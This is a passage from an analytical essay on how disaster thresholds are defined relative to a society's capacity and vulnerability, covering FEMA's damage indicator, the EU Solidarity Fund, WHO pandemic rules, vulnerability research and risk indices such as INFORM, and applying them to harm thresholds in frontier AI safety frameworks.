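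A month later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went further in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which ranks classes of crisis by "the relative ability of a state to respond". An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state and lead to human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

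The word "mismanaged" makes competence part of the definition. If two countries had identical hospitals but one government concealed the first cases of a new disease, the same outbreak might be a catastrophe only in that country. CNAS expects a disproportionate share of AI catastrophes to originate in China, partly because of the Communist Party's record of handling crises. Whether or not that forecast is right, a developer would find it very awkward to publish a threshold that depended on its opinion of each government's competence.

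CNAS also notes that AI could make states less able to cope by degrading the information available to the public. If a false report sent A's victims to a hospital with no free ventilators, some might die while ventilators elsewhere went unused. As with gas in the hospital, the hazard would both add to H and reduce R.

### De Boer's Medical Severity Index

None of these definitions tells a dispatcher what to do at the scene of an accident. An international working party proposed a medical definition of disaster in 1980, and doctors later developed a severity scale from 1 to 13. But as de Boer, in *Basics in Disaster Medicine*, admits, the scale can only score an event afterwards. De Boer, Brismar, Eldar and colleagues (1989), in *The medical severity index of disasters*, therefore proposed a calculation that a dispatcher could make while casualties were still arriving:

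**Medical severity index = (casualty load × severity of the incident) / total medical capacity**

If the result is above 1, the region needs outside help. De Boer calls this the "breaking point between accident and disaster".

Medical Algorithms, a reference site for clinicians, gives rough values for the formula. Severity is 1.5 when many serious injuries are likely, 0.5 when most injuries will be slight, and 1 for cases in between, such as traffic accidents. A general hospital can treat about 3 seriously injured patients per hour for every 100 beds, and most hospitals can work efficiently for up to eight hours.

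A region with 2,000 hospital beds can treat 60 such patients an hour, or 480 in eight hours. The table gives the index for three incidents in that region, and for one of the same incidents in a region with half as many beds.

| Incident | Casualties | Severity | Capacity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 300 | 1.5 | 480 | 0.94 |
| Larger bombing | 400 | 1.5 | 480 | 1.25 |
| Riot with mostly slight injuries | 400 | 0.5 | 480 | 0.42 |
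| First bombing, in a region with 1,000 beds | 300 | 1.5 | 240 | 1.88 |

The region can just manage the first bombing, but another 21 casualties would push the index above 1. Medical capacity also depends on getting patients to hospital beds. An ambulance crew can move about two patients an hour, so the region needs 30 crews to keep its hospitals fully occupied. If it has only 20, then 40 patients an hour reach hospital, the eight-hour capacity drops to 320, and the index for the first bombing rises from 0.94 to 1.41, which more beds would not reduce.

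Bayram and Zuabi (2012), in *Disaster Metrics*, removed the severity multiplier, counted only critical and moderate casualties, and divided that number by a total capacity that covers hospitals and rescue services. A score above 1 is a medical disaster, and a score between 0.9 and 1 is a "crisis". This warning band serves the same purpose as a cautious k, because it prompts people to act before capacity runs out.

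There is little evidence that these formulas work. Researchers later applied de Boer's approach to the 2000 explosion of a fireworks depot in Enschede, in the Netherlands. They judged that it had worked adequately, although its figures differed from what happened. Bayram and Zuabi asked others to test their model on future events.

The index also illustrates that calculating with capacity requires a narrow definition of it. The index covers only medical care for physical injuries over about eight hours. A cyberattack on a payment system would need a different R, measured in a different unit and over a different period.

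### The Stafford Act and FEMA's damage indicator

The United States uses a capacity test to decide when to provide federal disaster aid. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, a governor who asks the president to declare a major disaster must find that an effective response is "beyond the capabilities of the State and the affected local governments". A declaration can release several kinds of aid, including Public Assistance, which mainly pays to repair infrastructure.

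The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) advises the president on these requests. For Public Assistance, it divides the estimated cost of the damage by the state's population and compares the result with a per-person indicator. The indicator rose to $2.01 on 1 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math*. FEMA adjusts it each year for consumer prices, as it explained when setting an earlier figure of $1.84 (FEMA, 2023). A state with 5 million people would reach the current indicator at $10.05 million of damage.

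FEMA uses a separate and much higher indicator for recommending that the federal government pay a larger share of the costs. Its *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) puts this indicator at $189 per person for 2026, or $945 million for the same state.

FEMA sets R(s) at $2.01 multiplied by the population of state s. The legal test is whether a response is beyond a state's capabilities, but the formula uses only the state's population. Two states of 5 million people have the same R even if one is twice as rich and has a large disaster fund.

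The Stafford Act partly explains why the test is so crude. It forbids the government to deny aid solely because of an arithmetic formula or a sliding scale based on income or population. FEMA therefore can't base its recommendation on the indicator alone. It also considers factors such as heavy damage in one locality and other recent disasters in the same area.

Auditors have criticised the indicator for 25 years. In 2001 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out that FEMA's financial criteria ignored substantial differences in states' ability to pay, so federal money could go to states that did not need it. The indicator was then $1.04 per person, with a minimum of $1 million in total damage.

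In 2012 GAO again concluded that the indicator did not accurately reflect whether a state could respond or recover without federal help. It was also out of date, because it was not adjusted for inflation between 1986 and 1999. If it had risen with prices since 1986, it would have been $2.07 in 2012 instead of $1.35, and if it had risen with personal incomes, it would have reached $3.57 in 2011. Of the 508 declarations GAO checked from fiscal years 2004 to 2011, 25% would not have met the price-adjusted indicator and 44% would not have met the income-adjusted one. Today's indicator of $2.01 is still below the price-adjusted figure for 2012.

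GAO suggested that total taxable resources, a measure of how much income a state could tax, would better indicate what the state could afford. If FEMA set the limit at 0.004% of those resources, a state with $500 billion would have to absorb $20 million of damage, and a state with $250 billion would have to absorb $10 million, regardless of their populations.

DHS Office of Inspector General (2012), the internal watchdog of FEMA's parent department, also found that many recent disasters would not have met an updated indicator. It recommended a change. According to the report, FEMA refused, replying that the indicator clearly determined the "severity, magnitude and impact" of a disaster and that retroactive changes would affect disasters already under way. The concern about retroactive changes is reasonable, but severity and impact are part of H, and the auditors complained mainly about R.

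One advantage of FEMA's formula is that a state can't make it easier to qualify by running down its reserves or closing fire stations, because neither affects the calculation. GAO's alternative has much the same advantage, since a state is unlikely to shrink its economy to claim disaster aid. Any threshold based on actual preparedness would need some protection against deliberate cuts to preparedness.

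### Who decides that a state cannot cope

Because the indicator is only advisory, the decision is political. The president alone makes it, and Congress has no formal role (Congressional Research Service, 2007). An Associated Press analysis in July 2026 found that President Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid and that denials disproportionately affected Democratic-led states (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says*, 2026).

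This pattern does not prove favouritism, because some states may have made weaker requests. But without a credible measure of capacity, favouritism is hard to rule out. If the president refuses a request, the governor can show how much damage there was, but has no agreed way to show that the state could not pay for it. A developer that estimated R for its own models would face a different temptation, since a generous estimate would let it release more of them.

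Changes in federal policy also make it harder to say what a state's capacity is. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, reported in September that states were unsure what support they could count on. In October, the head of FEMA told them to build up their reserves and emergency capabilities so they could handle most disasters alone, according to Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). R may have fallen this year if it includes the federal help a state can expect. If it includes only the state's own resources, it hasn't changed, but exceeding it has become more dangerous.

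### The EU Solidarity Fund and the pandemic emergency

The EU has a simpler way to allow for differences between countries. Its Solidarity Fund helps governments to pay for the aftermath of major natural disasters. Under the fund's regulation, a disaster is major if the direct damage exceeds either €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's gross national income. A country has to meet only one of these tests, so the lower limit is the one that counts:

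**Limit = the smaller of €3 billion and 0.6% of national income**

The two amounts are equal when national income is €500 billion. Below that, the limit depends on the size of the economy. A country with an income of €100 billion qualifies once damage exceeds €600 million, so a €1 billion flood would be a major disaster there. The same flood would not be major in a country with an income of €1 trillion, where damage must exceed the fixed sum of €3 billion. Under the relative test alone, that country's limit would be €6 billion.

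National income is only a rough proxy for capacity. A country with excellent emergency services has the same limit as a badly prepared country of equal income. But statisticians publish the figure every year, anyone can check the calculation, and governments have little reason to understate their income to qualify for aid after a disaster that may never happen. The fixed sum is also adjusted for inflation, unlike the $1 billion limit in California's AI law. In 2020 the EU extended the fund to major public health emergencies and halved the limits for them, to €1.5 billion in 2011 prices or 0.3% of national income. For these emergencies, the limits apply to what the government spends on its response.

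For pandemics, the World Health Organization's member states adopted a test that mentions capacity directly but has no formula. They amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 to create a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert. The amendments took effect in September 2025, although not in countries that rejected them, such as the United States. A pandemic emergency is a communicable disease that already counts as an international public health emergency and meets four further conditions:

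- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it has exceeded the capacity of those countries' health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it
- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

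Exceeding capacity is necessary here but not enough. A virus would not qualify if it overwhelmed hospitals in one country but never left it, or if it spread everywhere but health systems could easily treat it. The words "high risk" allow the WHO's director-general to act before hospitals fill up. They also add likelihood, which is missing from the harm limits in AI frameworks, although the regulations put no number on it. The regulations also don't specify how many health systems must be at risk or how to measure their capacity, so the director-general has to judge, with advice from a committee of experts.

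### Can anyone measure capacity before a crisis?

All these rules assume that someone can estimate a society's capacity beforehand. A serious objection is that people create part of that capacity during the crisis, and nobody can know R in advance if it depends on what they improvise. Quarantelli observed that survivors did most of the search and rescue even after the catastrophic earthquake in Armenia. No official count of rescue workers would have included them. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* describes hospitals that had to develop extra capacity as they received the victims of an explosion.

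Hospital planners deal with part of this problem by defining three levels of capacity. Conventional capacity uses the space, staff and supplies of an ordinary day. Contingency capacity departs from daily practice but has little or no effect on patients' care. Crisis capacity provides the best care possible in the circumstances, but that care falls below the usual standard.

Suppose B's 400 ventilators are its conventional capacity. It could treat 550 people by borrowing machines from operating theatres, and could give 800 people some help with breathing by using improvised equipment. Which of these levels counts as B's capacity affects the two attacks on B very differently.

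| Capacity level | R | H / R, attack with 500 patients | H / R, attack with 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Contingency | 550 | 0.91 | 3.6 |
| Crisis | 800 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

Whether the smaller attack triggers the rule depends on how much B improvises, but B cannot handle the larger attack however much it improvises. The objection is therefore strongest for events close to the threshold and much weaker for the extreme events that worry AI developers most.

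Hospitals can also test their capacity in advance. *A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity* defines surge capacity as the number of simulated casualties that a hospital can handle without preventable deaths or complications. This gives R a clear meaning and includes some of the improvisation, because staff respond to the simulated casualties as they arrive. But the study omits the detailed figures for individual hospitals on security grounds. If a safety framework relied on such figures, outsiders might not be able to check them.

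Simulations can also show that a hospital has overestimated its capacity. *Hospital Resource Planning for Mass Casualty Incidents* examined a hospital in Vienna whose disaster plan assumed it could treat five severely injured patients. In the simulation, such patients waited up to 168 minutes for a lifesaving operation, but without one, most would bleed to death after about 120 to 180 minutes in hospital. The realistic maximum appeared to be three patients. If four arrived, H / R would be 0.8 using the plan's capacity figure and 1.33 using the simulation's.

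A rule-maker would probably do best to set R at contingency capacity, test it by simulation, and keep crisis capacity as a reserve. Counting crisis care as ordinary capacity would mean accepting in advance that some patients will get substandard treatment. But even a tested figure applies only to the kind of event the staff rehearsed. A hospital that has practised for bombings may know very little about how many patients it could treat if a cyberattack disabled its equipment.

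## Vulnerability: why the same hazard does different harm

So far, the gas attack has produced 2,000 patients in each country, but countries differ in how vulnerable their people are, as well as in hospital capacity. Suppose 10,000 people breathe the gas in each country. In A, 20% of them need a ventilator, but in B, where lung disease is more common, 30% do. B now has 3,000 patients for its 400 ventilators, so its ratio of load to capacity rises from 5 to 7.5, even though the model, the gas and the hospitals are the same.

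Many disaster researchers think that differences in vulnerability explain most of the harm that earthquakes and storms do. If they are right, a threshold based only on the hazard leaves out much of what makes that hazard dangerous.

### The case against "natural" disasters

The idea is old. After the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the city's crowded housing had added to the toll. The modern version dates from *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* (1976), in which O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner observed that disasters were becoming more frequent without any sign of a matching change in the earth or the climate. They concluded that people must be becoming more vulnerable. Hewitt (1983) criticised specialists for treating disasters as exceptions to normal life, when the conditions of normal life largely determine who suffers.

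The standard statement of this view is *At Risk*, which Blaikie and colleagues first published in 1994. The second edition (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003) defines vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their circumstances that affect how well they can "anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. This definition is broader than the UN's because it includes coping, which a capacity-relative threshold already counts in R.

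The book's clearest example is the 1976 earthquake in Guatemala, which a journalist called a "class-quake". Slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan people in poor towns died at the highest rates, while middle-class families had stronger houses on safer ground. But Wisner and colleagues also describe how a cloud of carbon dioxide from Lake Nyos in Cameroon killed 1,700 people in their sleep in 1986, rich and poor alike. They consider such events rare, but say the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–19 also killed with little apparent distinction between social groups. These exceptions deserve more weight in AI policy than in earthquake policy, because toxic gases and pandemics are among the main threats that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

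### The Pressure and Release model

Policymakers need to know how poverty leads to a particular death in a particular flood. Saying that poor people are vulnerable explains little, since many poor people never experience a disaster. The Pressure and Release model traces the process in stages, which Wisner and colleagues call a "chain of causation". Root causes produce dynamic pressures, which produce unsafe conditions, and a disaster happens when a hazard strikes people living in those conditions.

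Hurricane Mitch, which struck Central America in 1998, is a good case because the anthropologist Susan Stonich had described the danger in Honduras six years earlier. *Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN)* (Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues, 2016) sets out the argument roughly as follows.

| Stage | Meaning | Honduras |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | Long-standing ways of distributing power and resources | A development model based on export agriculture, which impoverished local people |
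| Dynamic pressures | Current processes that turn root causes into local dangers | Fewer owners held more of the land; displaced families cleared forest or moved to the cities |
| Unsafe conditions | How people are living when the hazard arrives | Insecure houses on deforested hillsides and flood plains, dirty water, malnutrition |
| Hazard | The event itself | Mitch's unprecedented rainfall |

A root cause differs from a dynamic pressure partly in how long ago it arose. Wisner and colleagues' *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an extract from their book, treats the Spanish decision in 1521 to build on a drained lake bed as a root cause of Mexico City's vulnerability to earthquakes. Recent migration into a city would be a dynamic pressure.

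The "release" in the model's name comes from working back along the same chain. Honduras could have changed the unsafe conditions by moving families off the hillsides, or eased the pressures by replanting forests and limiting the concentration of land ownership. Changing root causes takes longer and usually means taking power or property away from someone.

Stonich underestimated the scale of the damage but, according to Oliver-Smith and colleagues, predicted its nature exactly. This prediction is much better evidence for the model than an explanation written after the event, when it is easy to find something in a country's history that looks like a root cause.

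Honduras also shows a weakness in the model, which treats the hazard and vulnerability as separate. Wisner and colleagues attribute most of the deaths from Hurricane Mitch to floods and landslides that more forest cover could have prevented. Deforestation therefore made the hazard worse, in addition to putting people in its path.

Wisner and colleagues summarise their view in the "pseudo-equation" risk = hazard × vulnerability, where vulnerability also reflects how many people are exposed. Nobody can put exact numbers into it, but because the factors are multiplied, there is no disaster if either is zero, and halving either one halves the risk. So there is no correct way to say how much of a disaster is due to each factor, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

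### Haiti, Chile and St Maarten

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck about 25 km from Port-au-Prince, the capital of Haiti. On 27 February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off the coast of Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 525 people, some of them in the tsunami that followed.

Nobody knows how many people died in the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Oliver-Smith and colleagues give a reported toll of 222,750, and Wdowinski, Hong and colleagues (2010) put it above 230,000. The toll was revised to 316,000 in 2011, according to QuakeFYI's *The 2010 Haiti Earthquake*. Independent estimates are lower. Kolbe and colleagues (2010), in *Mortality, crime and access to basic needs before and after the Haiti earthquake*, surveyed households and estimated about 159,000 deaths in Port-au-Prince. In a draft report for the US aid agency, the anthropologist Timothy Schwartz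 (2011) put the total between 46,000 and 85,000.

The highest of these figures is about 600 times Chile's toll, and the lowest is still about 88 times, so the gap is large whichever figure is right. But the dispute is a problem for anyone who wants to use death tolls as a precise measure of harm. Even in California, estimates of the toll of the 1994 Northridge earthquake range from 33 to more than 150, depending on who decides which deaths the earthquake caused.

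Social conditions in Haiti were dangerous. About 86% of the capital's people lived in slum conditions, and the country had no effectively enforced building code, according to Earthquake Tracker's *2010 Haiti Earthquake*. The anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith called the disaster the culmination of a 500-year earthquake. *Haitian Earthquake 500 Years in the Making* (Doody, 2010) summarises his argument that slavery, reparations, an embargo and heavy debt had left Haiti vulnerable from its earliest years, whereas Chile had introduced safeguards such as building codes.

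Differences in hazard and exposure also explain some of the gap, though we can't work out how much from the death tolls alone. Magnitude measures the energy an earthquake releases at its source, but damage to buildings depends on how strongly the ground shakes beneath them. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and very close to a city of about 3 million people, while Chile's was offshore and much further from its capital.

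Chile also had more recent experience of major earthquakes than Haiti. The last major earthquakes on Haiti's fault zone were in 1751 and 1770, according to ENS's *The Haiti 2010 Earthquake*, and most Haitians did not know they were at risk. In 1960 Chile had the most powerful earthquake ever recorded, and it had another large one in 1985. Frequent hazards give a society reasons to prepare, so Chile may be less vulnerable partly because it has more earthquakes. Even a rich country facing a new kind of AI-enabled attack would be closer to Haiti's position, because nobody there would have lived through one.

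When Hurricane Luis hit the Caribbean island of St Maarten in 1995, the Dutch side suffered far more damage than the French side, even though the French side had stronger winds and heavier rain. The Dutch side's direct losses equaled a year's GDP. Oliver-Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to building control. On the French side, owners needed independent inspections of design and construction to get insurance, and lenders also required certificates. The Dutch side used a mix of standards with looser supervision. But the Dutch side may have had more property to lose, and one storm on one island can't establish a general rule.

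### Income, institutions and time

Comparing many countries reduces the chance that one unusual event decides the result. Economist Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), quoted in Crikey, opens by reporting that 14 major earthquakes in India killed 32,117 people from 1980 to 2002, while 18 in the United States killed 143. That is about 2,300 deaths per earthquake in India and 8 in the United States. India is far more densely populated, so exposure probably accounts for some of the gap.

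Kahn then examined 73 countries over the same period. Richer countries did not have fewer natural disasters, but fewer of their people died in them. By one of Kahn's estimates, a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. These findings count against the idea that geography alone explains the higher death tolls in poor countries. But income is linked to many other things, such as the quality of roads and the age of the population, so it is hard to say which of them saves lives.

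*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) looks separately at whether an extreme event becomes a disaster and how much damage it then does. Countries with a larger public sector were better at preventing harm altogether, and those that raised more of their revenue from income taxes were better at reducing it. Collecting income tax requires good records and competent officials, which presumably also help in an emergency.

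The answer also depends on the unit used to measure harm. Wisner and colleagues reproduce Red Cross figures for 2,557 disasters between 1991 and 2000, with countries grouped by the UN's Human Development Index, which measures income, health and education.

| Human development | Deaths per disaster | Loss per disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,052 | $79 million |
| Medium | 145 | $209 million |
| High | 23 | $636 million |

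The average disaster killed about 46 times as many people in the least developed countries as in the most developed, but cost about an eighth as much. People in rich countries have more valuable property to lose, and protecting lives is often easier than protecting buildings. An absolute threshold would therefore tend to pick out disasters in rich countries if it counted dollars and in poor countries if it counted deaths. The figures don't adjust for the strength of each event or the number of people in its path. They may also understate the benefits of development, because an earthquake that a rich country survives without casualties may never enter a disaster database.

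Bangladesh has become much less vulnerable to cyclones without becoming rich. Haque and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, put the toll at 500,000 in the cyclone of 1970 and 4,234 in Cyclone Sidr in 2007. A cyclone in 1991 killed about 140,000. The population roughly doubled between 1970 and 2007, so more people were probably exposed, yet deaths fell by more than 99%. Haque and colleagues credit early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans and embankments. Luck also played a part. The 1970 surge arrived at high tide, whereas Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest where few people live. But these differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall.

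Formetta and Feyen (2019) looked for a similar trend worldwide in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*. They divided deaths by the number of people exposed, and economic losses by the GDP exposed, so that growing populations and economies would not hide the change. Between 1980–89 and 2007–16, the average death rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level and the loss rate to about a fifth. Poor countries were still more vulnerable than rich ones, but the gap had narrowed. Differences in the hazards could still explain some of the decline, since a few exceptional droughts or storms can dominate a decade's deaths. Better reporting of small disasters in recent years could also have lowered the average.

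The combined evidence that vulnerability strongly affects how much harm a hazard does is strong, although no single comparison can measure the effect exactly. The evidence also suggests that vulnerability can change several-fold within a few decades, so a safety framework that used it would need to keep its estimates up to date.

### Objections to the concept

The historian Greg Bankoff objects to describing regions in terms of vulnerability at all. *Rendering the World Unsafe* (2001) argues that Western writers once described large parts of the world as "tropical" and diseased, later as underdeveloped, and now as vulnerable. In Bankoff's view, each label presents a region as dangerous and backward and gives outsiders a reason to intervene.

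Wisner and colleagues accept that this history is accurate, but set the argument aside because they can't see how to use it to prevent disasters or improve relief. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer deciding where to put a cyclone shelter, but less satisfactory for a company that might publish a ranking of countries by how badly they would cope with its products. The ranking could discourage investment, or give the company an excuse to withhold useful models from the countries at the bottom. Bankoff's argument is a good reason to ask who applies the label and what they do with it, though it doesn't refute the evidence about deaths.

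A related complaint is that calling people vulnerable makes them sound helpless. Wisner and colleagues admit that earlier work, including some of their own, had this fault. Almost everyone can do something to protect themselves and their neighbours, and the second edition gives more attention to how they do it. In Bangladesh, for example, thousands of volunteers spread cyclone warnings in their own communities, which an estimate of vulnerability based only on income would miss.

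Middleton and O'Keefe (1998) objected on logical grounds that the theory is circular: people are vulnerable because they are poor and lack resources, and they are poor and lack resources because they are vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues reply that vulnerability differs from poverty because it also depends on a particular physical danger at a particular time. They add that a vicious circle, in which each disaster leaves people less able to withstand the next, is a real process and not an error in reasoning. Their reply works as long as researchers can identify vulnerability before the disaster, as Stonich did. If researchers infer vulnerability from the death toll and then use it to explain the death toll, their reasoning is still circular. Index-makers face the same problem when they try to score vulnerability.

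### A hazard with a developer

*At Risk* deliberately leaves out technological hazards. Wisner and colleagues wanted to correct explanations that blamed nature for disasters, and they saw little point in applying the argument to factory explosions, which nobody blames on nature. They do briefly discuss Bhopal in India, where toxic gas escaped from a chemical plant in 1984. Poor migrants had built dense settlements around the plant, so the people who died were partly victims of the same pressures that push families onto unsafe hillsides. Even a complete explanation of why they lived there would not excuse the people who ran the plant.

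Nobody controls an earthquake, so blaming social conditions for the deaths moves attention to governments, landlords and builders, who could have prevented some of them. But a developer has a good deal of control over its AI model, and blaming social conditions for the model's harm could move attention from the developer to hospitals and families, who have much less control.

The contrast isn't absolute. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* points out that hazards may be natural, man-made or a mixture of the two. Through climate change, human activity now affects some storms. People can also reduce a natural hazard directly, as engineers have tried to do at Lake Nyos by using pipes to release the gas safely. Radix's *Unnatural hazards* notes that some people use the phrase "unnatural disaster" for all disasters, because vulnerability is social, and others only for events such as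 wars and mechanical failures. With frontier AI, however, a small number of companies decide what the most capable models can do and who can use them.

In the gas attack, 3,000 of the 10,000 people exposed in B need a ventilator. That number would fall to 1,500 if the developer's safeguards left the attackers able to make only enough gas to reach 5,000 people, or if B halved its residents' susceptibility to the gas. Since both measures have the same effect, we can't use the patient count to decide whether the developer or B's government ought to act. That depends on who created the danger, who can reduce it most cheaply, and who agreed to bear it. People in B may never have used the model or had any say in its release.

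Vulnerability may even mean we should expect more of the developer. A driver who knows there is a school round the corner has a reason to slow down, and saying that adults would have got out of the way would be a poor defence. Likewise, a developer who knows that many people in B have weak lungs seems to have a reason to use stronger safeguards. The same reasoning is less comfortable when applied to A, because if low vulnerability there allowed weaker safeguards, the developer would take some of the benefit of the protection that people in A had paid for.

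An attacker can choose country B because it has only 400 ventilators, whereas a cyclone's path doesn't depend on how many ventilators a country has. Records of natural disasters could therefore understate how much vulnerability matters for deliberate attacks, since it may affect where attacks happen as well as how much harm they do.

A developer can also lose its ability to limit the hazard. When only one company has a dangerous capability, it can restrict access and reduce the hazard in every country at once. Once rivals have copied the capability and anyone can download it, no single developer can do that, and the hazard becomes more like a storm that people can only prepare for. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, a society can reduce its vulnerability while the developer is still limiting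 the hazard.

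## Indices of vulnerability and coping capacity

A government needs to know where its society is weakest to use an adaptation buffer well, and a developer needs to estimate R, the load that a society can handle, to apply a capacity-relative threshold. Both could look to composite indices, which combine several indicators into a single score using a stated formula. Several indices already compare countries' vulnerability and capacity, and researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. Most of these indices are poor estimates of R, largely because of how researchers build them.

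### How to build a composite index

Suppose a health agency wants to score countries on their capacity to cope with the gas attack. Nobody can observe coping capacity directly, so the agency picks indicators it can count, such as hospital beds per 1,000 people and the share of ambulance crews trained to treat chemical injuries.

Beds and percentages have different units, so the agency rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 10. The usual formula is:

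**Score = 10 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)**

If countries range from 0.5 to 10.5 beds per 1,000 people, a country with 4.5 beds scores 4. If the best-equipped country then builds more hospitals and reaches 16.5 beds, the first country's score falls to 2.5, even though it still has 4.5 beds. The INFORM Risk Index, which UN agencies and the European Commission use to compare countries' risk of humanitarian crises, limits this effect by taking its minimum and maximum from ten years of data and leaving out extreme values.

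Some data will be missing. When a country doesn't report its adult literacy rate, one of four indicators in INFORM's score for communication, INFORM averages the other three. For Luxembourg, this is equivalent to assuming that 95% of adults can read, the same rate as in Malaysia (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024, *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*).

The agency then weights each indicator, mostly by judgement. In INFORM (2023), development and deprivation make up half of the socio-economic vulnerability score, and inequality and dependence on aid make up a quarter each. Someone who thought inequality mattered most could defend different weights and get a different ranking.

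The last step is to combine the scores, and the choice of formula can reverse the result. An arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root if there are two, the cube root if there are three, and so on. Countries C and D, both invented, have the following scores, where 10 is best.

| Country | Ambulances | Hospitals | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
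|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The arithmetic mean ranks C first because its excellent ambulances make up for its lack of hospitals, while the geometric mean ranks D first because it penalises unbalanced scores. For a gas attack, the geometric mean seems more accurate, since an ambulance is little use if it has nowhere to take the patient. But even the geometric mean may overrate C. As with the ambulance crews in the Medical Severity Index, the scarcest resource may limit how many patients a region can treat, in which case the agency should compare only the lowest scores, 1 and 4.

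### The INFORM Risk Index

INFORM's *Results and data* describes the index's purpose as identifying countries at risk of crises that "could overwhelm national response capacity". That is almost the definition of a capacity-relative threshold. The 2024 edition covers 191 countries and has 74 indicators, which INFORM groups into three dimensions:

- **Hazard and exposure** covers natural hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and epidemics, and human ones, mainly conflict.
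- **Vulnerability** covers poverty, inequality and groups at particular risk, such as displaced people.
- **Lack of coping capacity** covers institutions, such as disaster planning and governance, and infrastructure, such as roads, communications and health care.

Each dimension has a score from 0 to 10, and higher scores are worse. INFORM's *Methodology* combines them with a geometric mean:

**Risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)**

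A country that scores 8 for hazard and exposure, 4 for vulnerability and 2 for lack of coping capacity has a risk score of 4, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores (64).

However, a country that scores 2, 4 and 8 on the same dimensions also gets a risk score of 4. The first country has frequent earthquakes and good emergency services, while the second has few earthquakes but would struggle with a serious one. An aid agency may be right to treat them alike, because it wants to know where a crisis is likely next. A developer wants to know what would happen if its model helped someone attack. The number of earthquakes doesn't help predict that, so the developer would do better to drop the first dimension. The geometric mean of the other two is 2.8 for the first country and 5.7 for the second.

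A geometric mean can also understate risk when high scores are bad. A country that scores 9 for natural hazards and 1 for human ones would get 3, and would look safer than a country that scores 4 for both. INFORM avoids this at the lower levels of the index by reversing the scores, combining them, and then reversing the result, which gives the first country about 6.5 and the second 4. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek suggest a small change to the reversed scale, but conclude that INFORM's scores and risk classes are robust to different formulas and weights.

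A stable score can still be hard to interpret. In the mid-2025 edition, the Philippines scored 5.2 and ranked 36th for risk, which put it in the "high" class, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines 2nd Worst in Region for Crisis Preparedness*. In the 2026 edition its score rose to 5.3, but BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) reported that it was in the "medium" class. Since INFORM assigns classes by score, the boundary between them must have moved. If a safety framework required extra safeguards for countries in the "high" class, the Philippines would have lost them even though its score had worsened slightly.

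One INFORM measure looks more like a shortfall. The "vulnerability gap" in its climate-change index estimates how much a country would have to reduce its vulnerability or increase its coping capacity to keep its risk at today's level as the climate changes. A similar gap for AI could show how much a country's defences must improve as models become more capable. But the gap is measured from today's risk, so a country that is already badly prepared could close it and still be badly prepared.

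### Other indices that rank places

The WorldRiskIndex covers more countries than INFORM but fewer hazards. A German alliance of aid organisations publishes it with Ruhr University Bochum to guide disaster prevention in 193 countries. It draws on about 100 indicators and is the geometric mean of two scores, exposure and vulnerability. Exposure covers earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, cyclones, droughts and sea-level rise. Vulnerability covers a society's susceptibility to harm and its lack of coping and adaptive capacities. A country with an exposure of 25 and a vulnerability of 36 scores 30, the square root of 25 × 36.

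Scores could in theory reach 100, but the highest is about 46. The WorldRiskReport therefore bases its classes, from "very low" to "very high", on the distribution of countries' scores over 20 years. This is a sensible way to compare countries, but a "low" risk is only lower than in most other countries and may still be more than a country can handle. The index also excludes industrial accidents and armed conflict, the types of hazard closest to an attack using AI.

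The Social Vulnerability Index works at a smaller scale, comparing counties in the United States. Susan Cutter and two colleagues published it in 2003. They began with 42 variables, such as income, age, type of housing and dependence on a single industry. They reduced these to 11 factors using principal component analysis, a statistical method that groups variables that tend to rise and fall together. A county's score is the sum of its factor scores, weighted equally.

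The index measures each variable by how far a county is from the average, so it cannot show whether the whole country is becoming safer. If the poverty rate halved in every county, each county's standardised poverty score would stay the same. A county-level index could still help with a capacity-relative threshold, because national figures hide local differences. Country A's 3,000 free ventilators would be less useful if most were 500 km from the attack.

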